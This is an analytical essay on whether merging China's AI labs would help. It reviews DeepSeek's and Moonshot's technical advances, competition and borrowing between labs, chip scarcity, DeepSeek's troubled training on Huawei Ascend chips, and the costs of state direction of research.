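A single programme does best when people know what to build and the main difficulty is scale. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. Chinese labs are often in this position when an American company releases a new kind of model, as they were after OpenAI's o1. They know that a method exists but still have to work it out. A large training run with a proven method is also a good use of pooled chips, because there is less need to spread them across several approaches.

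Several independent labs do better than one large programme when nobody knows which method will work and small experiments are informative. Both conditions hold in the search for new model designs and for ways to get more from limited compute. Independence helps most if the labs have different ideas and the ideas that work spread between them. It helps much less if every lab is copying the same American model with too few chips to improve on it.

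A merger would therefore be more useful to China while it is catching up than when it is close to the frontier and has fewer examples to follow. AI development also requires large training runs and a search for new methods at the same time, so a merged lab would need to concentrate its chips for the runs without ending the search. The Manhattan Project did something similar by funding backup approaches before anyone knew whether it would need them. A merged AI lab would have to guarantee chips to teams whose ideas its own leaders doubted, even when the main model was behind schedule.

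## How recent Chinese advances came about

In July 2024, DeepSeek had just improved on attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. An AI researcher told the Chinese publication 36Kr that hardly anyone had managed this, and that most companies would reject such a proposal at the planning stage. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the article, in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, credits the idea to a single young researcher. Other people credit Chinese advances to competition between labs or to a shortage of chips. The explanation matters because a merger would end most of the competition and ease the shortage, and might make it harder for one researcher to start something new.

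### Compressed attention memory

While a language model writes a reply, it stores keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. The keys help the model find relevant tokens, and the values carry their content. In a long text, this key-value cache takes up much of the chip's fast memory, so the chip can serve fewer people at once.

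Earlier methods shrank the cache by making several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values, but the models then performed worse, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), stores a compressed version instead. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps. If h is the model's internal description of a token, the model first calculates a much shorter list of numbers, c:

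c = W₁ × h

It stores c, along with a small key for the token's position. When it needs the full keys (k) and values (v), it rebuilds them:

k = W₂ × c and v = W₃ × c

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are grids of numbers that the model learns in training, so it also learns what it can leave out with little effect on its performance.

The 36Kr article says MLA cut memory use to 5–13% of the standard amount. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, although V3 has the most parameters of the three.

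According to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, multi-head latent attention (MLA) began when a researcher at the company was summarising how attention mechanisms had evolved and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek then set up a team, which spent months getting it to work, and used MLA in its V2 model, released in May 2024. The company publicly acknowledged having 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but ChinaTalk cites an outside analyst's guess that it had more than 50,000 newer Hopper chips, so its computing power at the time is very uncertain.

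### Sparse expert models

V2 also used a mixture of experts, a design that divides part of a model into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Google had built such models years earlier. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) divided the experts into smaller, more specialised ones and set aside some shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. A DeepSeek model with these changes and 16 billion parameters matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation.

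Mixture-of-experts models tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek added an adjustable number to each expert's selection score. The software lowers this number when an expert gets too many tokens and raises it when the expert gets too few. The number affects which experts the model chooses but not how much weight it gives their output.

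DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Training it took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said this excluded earlier research and test runs. If V3's final run took the same share of research spending as final runs did at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax, the full cost was roughly $25–58 million.

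### Reinforcement learning and R1

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model, R1. A standard way to do this uses a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will score. The trainer can then encourage answers that do better than predicted. In early 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need the second model. The model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and the software compares each score with the group's average:

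Advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.7 for the correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Dropping the second model saves memory and computation.

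GRPO works well when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Liang told 36Kr in July 2024 that these were closed, verifiable systems in which a model might teach itself, and that they were one of DeepSeek's three main bets. OpenAI introduced o1 two months later. By the end of the year, a preview of R1 had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek had the method and the interest in mathematics before o1 appeared, but o1 showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense. We can't tell how soon DeepSeek would have built R1 without that example.

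According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still used GRPO to train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

### Muon

Muon is an optimiser, a rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. For nearly ten years almost everyone used an optimiser called AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Muon adjusts a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the changes so that a few strong patterns don't dominate the update.

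The training algorithm Muon came from outside the Chinese labs. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024, and Moonshot showed in February 2025 that it could work for larger language models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot changed Muon to shrink the parameters slightly at each step, as AdamW does, and adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot tested these changes on a model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens of text.

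Supporters of the Muon optimizer say that it trains a model to the same standard with half the computation. *Muon* (2025) found that it needed 48–52% as much computation as AdamW, but *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed only 10–15% fewer tokens. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that Muon progresses quickly at first but slows down late in training, so small tests may exaggerate its benefit.

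The difference matters because halving the computation a lab needs has the same effect as doubling its chips. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, either change is equivalent to about three months of progress, which matches the low end of the gain from a merger. A saving of 10–15% is equivalent to two or three weeks.

Moonshot was also lucky. *Dion3* (2026) explains that common training software happened to store parameters in a way that suited Muon. Moonshot's large models also had many small experts, like DeepSeek's, and Muon needs less extra computation on small grids of parameters. A design that DeepSeek had developed to save computation therefore made it easier for Moonshot to use the new optimiser.

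### New designs in 2026

Moonshot's next big change was to attention. Ordinary attention keeps an entry for every token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it as the model reads, so the model must forget some of the earlier text. An existing design, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole summary at the same rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, lets different parts of the summary fade at different rates, so the model can keep some kinds of information for longer.

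In July 2026 Moonshot used this in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that the new design, together with better data and training methods, made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year for the whole field, so Moonshot seems to have kept up with the usual rate of improvement.

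DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, built on an idea from ByteDance. Most language models have a residual connection, a path that carries information from each layer to the next. ByteDance researchers proposed "hyper-connections", which replace this path with several parallel ones and let the model mix information between them. DeepSeek found that stacking many such layers often made training unstable. It fixed this by requiring the entries of the mixing matrix to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so that mixing redistributes the signal without amplifying it.

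V4 also compresses groups of neighbouring tokens in the cache and reads only the most relevant groups. With a million tokens of text, the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 27% as much computation per new token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek-V3.2.

Five months after V4, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduced the main cache to 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base version matched V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a quarter as many active parameters. It trained on more text, but multiplying active parameters by training tokens suggests that training took a third to a half as much computation. If those tests are fair, better methods gave DeepSeek roughly the same benefit in five months as doubling its number of chips would have.

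### How the labs borrow from each other

Chinese labs publish most of these methods and release the models that use them, so a useful idea can spread without a merger.

| Method | Published by | Rival models that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, specialised experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
| Compressed attention memory | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance, September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) |
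| Muon for larger language models | Moonshot, February 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-4.5 (July 2025), DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash (2026) |

These methods took between five and nineteen months to reach a rival's main model. A merger might shorten these delays, but probably not by much, because the other labs could read about a method as soon as it came out. They still had to test it at scale and wait until they were training a new model, and a merged lab would have to do the same.

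Labs also publish the software needed to use a new method. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot released three of its training tools along with K3's parameters and a technical report. In a merged lab, engineers could also ask the original team for help, which should save some time.

Another advantage of separate labs is that they check each other's results. DeepSeek applied the Muon optimizer separately to each attention head in V4.1-Flash, and cited GLM-5 and K3 as evidence that this worked. Its rivals Zhipu and Moonshot had tried the method on those models, with their own data.

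### What competition changed

The low costs of DeepSeek's V2 set off a price war. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut the price of a basic model within five days. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its main model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices too. Lin (2026) puts ByteDance's cut at 99% in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, an essay that presents fierce domestic competition as a main cause of China's progress.

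But DeepSeek's research came before the price war. Liang said that his company's costs had fallen while it was exploring new designs, that it had set its price slightly above cost, and that the reaction surprised him. His rivals had much higher costs and were probably selling at a loss, which should have made them keen to adopt MLA. Alibaba cut its prices quickly, but its Qwen-2.5, released four months after V2, still needed nearly five times as much cache per token as DeepSeek-V3.

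Fear of failure doesn't explain DeepSeek's early work either. Liang's investment firm, High-Flyer, paid for everything, and DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy and no consumer app to promote. It was probably the Chinese start-up with the least to fear from its rivals. Moonshot had more to fear because it depended on investors and may have needed an impressive model to keep raising money.

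Lin also argues that price wars destroy profits across the industry, and points to DeepSeek's permanent 75% price cut for V4-Pro. However, prices varied widely in July 2026. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Zhipu charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). If customers will pay 17 times DeepSeek's price for a better model, competition gives labs a reason to improve quality as well as cut costs.

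Competition probably affects when labs release models, and whether they publish them, more than it affects where their ideas come from. Lin describes open weights as a way for companies to survive, because a free model can attract developers around the world. Liang says DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing and that it helps attract researchers, who like to see others build on their work. Both motives would be weaker in a merged lab, which would have no domestic rivals for customers and fewer for staff. If it stopped publishing, it would lose the improvements that outsiders make to its models.

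### Where the ideas began

Liang described DeepSeek as entirely "bottom-up". He said researchers chose their own work and could use the company's chips without approval, and management assigned more people and chips once an idea showed promise. MLA fits this description well, but the only evidence for how it began is Liang's account, and he had an obvious reason to make the company attractive to recruits. In CSET's translation of a separate interview, the scientist Mu-ming Poo also praises DeepSeek's small, largely unsupervised teams. Poo doesn't work at DeepSeek, so his praise mostly shows that the company has that reputation.

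DeepSeek's publications offer some indirect support. The company has often described a new component in a separate paper before using it in a main model, and these papers have different lead authors. Dai led the paper on small experts, Wang the one on balancing them, Xie the one on stabilising hyper-connections, and Cheng one on a new kind of memory. We would expect this if small groups develop ideas and the company adopts the best ones. But managers could also have assigned the topics, and nothing in the papers shows who chose them.

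Other parts of the record look more like central planning. Reducing the cache 437-fold took several generations of models, which suggests DeepSeek's leaders kept giving this work priority. R1 also came from one of the three areas the company had chosen to back. Liang's account is probably right about how some ideas start, but it understates how much the leaders decide what happens to them next.

Free access to chips is also easier to offer in a small company. When Liang gave the interview, he was still writing code and joining the researchers' discussions. A merged lab would have thousands of staff, and if they could all start experiments without asking, it would soon run out of chips for its main model. It could give teams fixed allowances, but someone would have to decide which teams deserved them.

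### Whether scarcity forced efficiency

Statements by the leaders of two labs support the idea that limited access to chips made Chinese labs more inventive. Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. According to Gordon, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and that this forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency.

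DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips. Their slow links would have left the chips idle during data transfers, so DeepSeek wrote software that sends data while the chips keep calculating. But much of this work only recovered speed that an unrestricted chip would have had. It took engineers' time and may have helped DeepSeek less than better chips would have.

As of 2024, a shortage of chips alone had not made Chinese labs more efficient than American ones. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the world's leading labs because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that their less efficient use of data doubled this again, to four times as much.

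A shortage of compute affects which improvements a lab looks for. MLA and V4's compressed cache let DeepSeek serve more people with the same chips. Moonshot needed to do the same, because a lack of compute forced it to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. But American companies also pay for their chips, so they have good reason to look for the same savings. They publish less about their methods, which makes Chinese labs look unusually inventive.

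Pooling chips would reduce the pressure to use compute efficiently but not remove it. A merged lab would have only two to three times as much usable compute as ByteDance, and it would still have to compete with American labs that could buy better chips. A team from DeepSeek or Moonshot might notice a bigger change, because it would start with much less compute than ByteDance. Some of its researchers might then try larger runs before looking for a more efficient method, but they could also test ideas they lack the compute to test today. The additional tests are likely to matter more, since small labs already have to skip experiments they want to run.

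Although DeepSeek is best known for doing a lot with limited computing power, it seems to want more chips. Lin reports that it preferred state-backed investors who could offer computing infrastructure to investors who could offer only money, so it evidently doesn't think the shortage is good for it.

### Compute and model quality

Compute alone does not determine which Chinese lab has the best model. ByteDance's 2025 spending on Nvidia chips could have bought roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents, enough in principle to supply all the chip-hours for V3's training in less than nine hours. Yet the Chinese model that reached third place in the world in July 2026 was Moonshot's K3. "More investments do not equal more innovation," Liang had told 36Kr two years earlier.

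K3 was also well ahead of GLM-5.2, a model from another start-up, Zhipu. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, while GLM-5.2 scored 46.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 70 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73. Moonshot admitted that K3 was still behind both American models overall, which makes its claims easier to believe.

These results show that having the most chips isn't enough to lead, but they don't show that chips are unimportant. No Chinese lab publishes how much compute it uses for research. ByteDance needs some of its chips to run a video platform and a popular AI assistant, while Moonshot, with fewer products, can put a larger share of its resources into one model. Moonshot's K3, the largest open-weight model at its release, may therefore have had more computing power behind it than the company's size suggests. That would be an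 argument for concentrating chips, though ByteDance could concentrate its own without merging.

The lead also changes too quickly for differences in total compute to explain it. Moonshot's K3 fell in the rankings within about two months as other companies released newer models, even though Moonshot still had its chips.

### American models, foreign research and early chips

Some of the quality of Chinese models may come from distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of using its models' answers without permission to train their own. Lin repeats the charge as fact but gives no evidence of how much distillation helped.

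Distillation can't explain the main design changes. A lab can't learn how to compress a cache or build an optimiser by collecting chatbot answers, because the answers don't reveal how the model works inside. The answers are more useful for teaching a finished base model to reason, write code or use tools. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash used no new algorithms at this stage and improved through more and better training data, so this is where borrowed answers could make the most difference. American labs have borrowed from Chinese models too. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 to create early training data for its Inkling model.

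Foreign research explains more of these advances. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design came after Google's, Muon came from outside China, and Kimi Delta Attention refines an existing design. DeepSeek also says that YOCO, a design from 2024, inspired the way V4.1-Flash halves the computation needed to read text. Chinese labs improved all of these, and sometimes did the difficult work of making them usable in a large model. But a merged lab could read the same papers, so this evidence doesn't favour either merged or separate labs.

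DeepSeek also had chips that most of its rivals didn't. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, began buying Nvidia processors for its AI work in 2019 and had more than 10,000 advanced ones before American restrictions took effect, according to Fortune (2025). The chips help explain why a small company could run ambitious experiments, but not why those experiments succeeded. Buying them also depended on one investor being free to make an unusual bet. A central authority probably wouldn't have given 10,000 scarce chips to a hedge fund with no record in language models.

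DeepSeek's success complicates the arguments on both sides of the merger debate. The company puts its chips and researchers into one main set of models, so its success shows that concentration can work. But DeepSeek was also free to ignore what Alibaba and ByteDance were doing, and a merged lab would lose that freedom while keeping the concentration.

### What a merged lab might have missed

Nobody can observe what would have happened if China had merged its labs in 2023, so any answer is a judgement about what seems plausible. Of these advances, a merged lab would have been most likely to miss MLA or find it later. Most Chinese companies were copying Llama at the time, and a lab run by their managers would probably have done the same. DeepSeek's researcher might still have had the idea, but he would have needed months of staff time and chips from managers who saw little reason to change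 the design.

A merged lab would probably still have built sparse expert models, since Google had already shown that they worked, but it might not have used smaller experts as DeepSeek did. It would almost certainly have built a reasoning model after seeing o1, as several other labs did. R1 might have arrived some months later or needed more computation, but the general approach didn't depend on one Chinese company.

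Whether a merger would have delayed China's use of the Muon optimiser depends on who would have run the merged lab. Moonshot had shown by February 2025 that Muon could work, but DeepSeek didn't use it in a main model until V4, fourteen months later. If DeepSeek's leaders had run the merged lab and no Moonshot team had been free to test Muon, China might have gone without it for at least that long. By then, the lab would have been two weeks to three months behind, depending on which estimate of Muon's savings is right. A three-month delay would cancel most of the three to five months that a merger's extra chips might gain.

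A merged lab might have developed stable hyper-connections sooner. ByteDance's researchers had the original idea, and DeepSeek's engineers worked out how to keep it stable. As colleagues, they could have found the instability together and perhaps fixed it before V4. But DeepSeek fixed it by working from a published paper, so a merger would have saved time on an advance that China was going to make anyway.

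## What state direction costs

Managers at any lab can reject unfamiliar ideas, but a Chinese lab may also face state direction, meaning government decisions about what it researches, which chips it uses, whom it hires and what it releases. The government can do this without a merger. In 2025 officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek, a private company, to train its next model on Chinese chips, and the attempt failed. A merger would make such pressure harder to escape because no other Chinese lab would be free to do something different.

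### DeepSeek's failed training run

Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after it released R1 in January 2025, according to three people cited in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. It couldn't complete a successful run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent to its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running a finished model). One person with knowledge of the matter said the training problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

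The same report gives two other reasons, that labelling the training data took longer than expected and that Liang Wenfeng wasn't satisfied with the model. In June, TechNode (2025) had relayed a report from The Information that instead blamed American restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. DeepSeek had reportedly used 50,000 Nvidia chips for R1, 30,000 of them H20s.

A later account from 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, also describes a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider said that DeepSeek was adapting to different chips at the time, that its staff disagreed about the direction of training, and that Liang's demands were hard to reconcile with the practical work. All these sources are anonymous, but two publications separately linked a failed run to a change of chips at about the same time, so it probably happened.

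DeepSeek and Huawei didn't respond to the Financial Times. About a week after its report, DeepSeek announced V3.1 and said the model's number format suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* explains that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had no built-in support for this kind of format. DeepSeek was evidently still preparing to use Chinese chips, but newer ones than those it had struggled with.

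### Why training is harder than inference

Neither company has explained exactly what failed. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, had slower links between them and came with worse software. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes frequent random crashes from which Huawei's chips didn't recover. It also reports that Huawei kept changing CANN, the software developers use to program the chips, so a model that ran on one generation could need significant changes to run on the next.

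Crashes matter much more in training than in serving customers. If a chip fails while serving customers, the others can carry on, but in a synchronised training run, one failure can stop them all and send the run back to its last saved copy. If each chip failed once in 1,000 days, a cluster of 10,000 would have about ten failures a day.

Slow links and immature software waste time even when nothing crashes. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes using Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which means adapting the model after it has already learned from a large body of text. The open-source software the team started with used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical capacity for useful calculation. In the team's initial measurements, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. DeepSeek's attention mechanism also suited the chips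 poorly, because its kernels spent most of their time moving data while the arithmetic circuits sat largely idle.

The team changed how it divided the work among the chips and rewrote many kernels, and the share of capacity in use rose to 34.22%. One normalisation step, which keeps numbers within a convenient range, became almost 12 times faster, but the main attention kernels improved by only 9–24%.

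The nearly threefold difference between the two rates could cancel a merger's whole gain from pooling. A lab that tripled its stock of Ascend chips but ran them at the lower rate would do no more useful work than with its original chips at the higher rate. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a loss of that size puts a lab nearly five months behind for as long as it lasts. One shared software team might fix the problem sooner, but only if the lab had time to do so before it had to switch.

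### Chinese chips in the 2026 models

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to Vedomosti (2026), a Russian newspaper relaying Bloomberg, the model was late because DeepSeek had spent months rewriting its software for Ascend. In the 36Kr account, the move to Ascend was also one cause of the delay, along with changes in how DeepSeek made decisions.

It isn't clear how much of V4's training ran on Huawei's chips. Huawei said its chips did some of it, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. ChinaTalk thinks the model probably still relied on Nvidia. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, reports testing one technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The technique overlaps communication with calculation in a mixture-of-experts model, and it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong baseline without it. That is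 good evidence that DeepSeek could run V4 well on Huawei's Ascend chips, but little evidence about which chips trained it.

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train the finished V4-Pro, adjusting all of its parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. But Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training despite their success in inference.

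The software has since improved. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several tools, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between a model's experts. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek couldn't otherwise get, and DeepSeek gives Huawei the demanding work it needs to prove the chips. They call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

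V5 will be the real test. Industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say DeepSeek plans to train it on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main hardware. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors training on domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering chips for it in the last quarter of 2026. If V5 succeeds, the trouble in 2025 will look more like an early investment than a waste.

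### How much of the delay Beijing caused

Nearly a year passed between R2's planned launch in May 2025 and V4's release. Official pressure can't explain the whole gap, because V4 was a new and much larger model and DeepSeek released other models in between. The reports of months spent on Ascend software suggest that switching chips caused a delay of a few months, but nobody outside the company can separate that delay from the effects of its other problems.

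Washington was also partly responsible. MERICS notes that in April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for H20 exports to China, with the presumption that it would refuse them. DeepSeek would have had good reason to try Ascend even if no official had suggested it. Pressure from Beijing sets a lab back only when it makes the lab do something it wouldn't otherwise have done.

After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again that summer, Chinese authorities told companies to justify their purchases. They also ordered a security review of Nvidia's chips and urged companies to buy domestic ones in the meantime, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that officials warned companies off the H20 over security and quality. The companies had wanted these chips, so this time the Chinese government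 was limiting their choices.

Demand for Chinese chips was already rising before these restrictions. Cambricon, which competes with Huawei, made a record profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, after losing 533 million a year earlier. *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) links this to official encouragement of domestic technology. The restrictions could add to such sales, and the money can fund better chips later. But the restrictions hurt the AI labs now, and it is too early to tell whether better chips will make up for that.

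In 2025 the other labs didn't have to wait for DeepSeek. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Alibaba's Qwen3 had adopted DeepSeek's core ideas, including its training algorithm for reasoning, and made them more efficient to use. Developers could switch to Qwen3. If a merged lab had changed chips and failed in the same way, China would have had no other frontier models.

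### Who gets the chips

When chips are scarce and officials decide who gets them, a state-owned company or a well-connected city may get them before a lab that would use them better. Researchers at that lab then have to wait or use clusters too small for their experiments. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) calls the distribution of AI chips among Chinese companies inefficient and names it as an example of waste in the government's AI policy.

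Regional competition makes the problem worse by spreading chips across many cities' computing centres. DeepSeek's V3 took about 57 days to train on 2,048 chips. One of the industry ministry's 1,024-chip centres would have needed nearly four months, even with equally good chips. Centres of this size are therefore useful for experiments but slow for training the largest models.

The evidence that such centres stand idle is weaker than people often assume. In early 2025, ChinaTalk described clusters as often underused. It later assumed that 20% of chips were in use at any moment, which would leave the equivalent of more than two million H100s idle. But that assumption covered private companies' chips as well as state ones, so it doesn't show how busy the state centres are.

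Officials can also favour one company before anyone knows whose technology is best. MERICS reports that Huawei has access to up to 70% of the capacity at SMIC, the only Chinese manufacturer able to make chips as advanced as Huawei's. Rival chip designers have to share the rest. This allocation may be sensible if Huawei has the best design, but it gives competitors less chance to show that theirs is better.

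Some local schemes let start-ups choose their own experiments, so officials don't have to pick research projects. According to MERICS, local governments give start-ups vouchers that typically cover 20–50% of their computing costs. Shenzhen, the most generous, offers up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would keep about 4,000 H100s running all year. The money is limited to certain places.

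A national merger might reduce the waste from regional competition, because cities would no longer be bidding for separate AI champions. But the merged lab could waste resources too, if senior managers or influential ministries got chips ahead of researchers with better ideas.

### Permission to start and permission to release

Liang says DeepSeek's researchers can use its chips without approval. A state programme would probably require written proposals before spending public money, particularly if earlier projects had disappointed. A team running month-long experiments, each dependent on the last one's results, can finish twelve a year. If each experiment also needs two weeks for approval, the team can finish only about eight. Extra chips wouldn't remove that delay, though the team could do other work while it waited.

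Waiting for approval to release a model takes less time away from research, because researchers can keep working during the two to five months of registration. Meanwhile, the company may lose revenue and feedback from users. Models used only for internal research don't need to be registered.

The present rules mainly concern political content. In July 2026, ChinaTalk found no sign that the government had closely examined Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 before their release, and the government didn't seem to monitor models for dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. Developers regularly talk to regulators informally, so they may have had discussions that outsiders didn't see.

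This could change as models become more capable. That month, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models and might keep some from the public entirely. In one of ChinaTalk's hypothetical scenarios, officials would share the blame if a model they approved caused harm, so they keep testing a strong model instead of releasing it. The state would still have the model, but foreign customers couldn't pay for it and outside developers couldn't improve it.

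ChinaTalk's four contributors put the chance that the government will keep the strongest model for itself at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. The contributor who gave 45% points to the secrecy around China's nuclear and satellite programme, though she also thinks a secret lab would be difficult to staff because the community of AI researchers is small and closely connected.

### Political goals and closed information

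A state lab would probably have jobs besides making better models. According to RAND, the Chinese government wants AI to strengthen the economy and the military, and is aiming for a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 and more than $1 trillion in added value elsewhere. If China had only one frontier lab, every ministry that wanted a frontier model would have to go to it.

If these requests took a third of the lab's computing power, they would delay its progress by a little under two months at the growth rates used above. If they took half, the delay would be about three months. But ByteDance already uses many of its chips for customers and other products, so state work would slow research only if it used more chips than the commercial work it replaced.

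Self-reliance can also become a goal in itself. Beijing supports Chinese alternatives to PyTorch and TensorFlow, the American software frameworks that most AI researchers use. MERICS found 684 results for Huawei's MindSpore on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, compared with more than 10,000 for each American framework. A lab ordered to switch would lose many tools that others have already written. There is little sign of such an order so far, and Huawei still writes extensions that let its chips work with the American frameworks.

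Restrictions on information could do more harm. The authorities block Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing AI models, and researchers face limits on foreign travel. Chinese labs still use Hugging Face to reach developers abroad. V4 rose to the top of the site's trending list faster than any earlier model, according to The Straits Times. A secret national lab would be much more isolated. Its researchers could still read foreign papers, but if the lab published nothing, it would get fewer suggestions and improvements from outsiders.

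### What happens after a failure

People who expect punishment for a failed project may choose safer ones or hide disappointing results. They may also keep a failing project going to avoid admitting a mistake. This could be particularly harmful in AI research, where labs run many experiments that don't work to find a few that do.

DeepSeek could respond to its failed run by going back to Nvidia. Managers of a state project might find that harder if its purpose was partly to show that China no longer needed American chips. They would face pressure to blame their engineers or try again with the same hardware before admitting that the Chinese chips weren't ready.

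There is little direct evidence that Chinese AI researchers work this way. ChinaTalk mentions the earlier crackdowns on the tech companies Ant Group and DiDi as lessons in obedience, but those companies weren't punished for failed research. The state has also tolerated expensive failures. Its semiconductor investment fund has had mixed results, including the collapse of a leading chipmaker, Tsinghua Unigroup, yet MERICS reports that the fund grew from 139 billion yuan in its first phase to 204 billion in the second and 340 billion in the third.

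### The record of state-backed institutes

China's state-backed AI institutes offer a more direct comparison with private labs. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) briefly looked like a world leader in 2021, when it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, so the parameter count made it sound more powerful than it was.

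Wu Dao didn't grow into a leading model family. The academy later released other models, including widely used open ones for searching text, but private companies have built the Chinese language models that compete at the frontier. Some of Wu Dao's researchers helped build those models. Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin worked on it before founding Moonshot.

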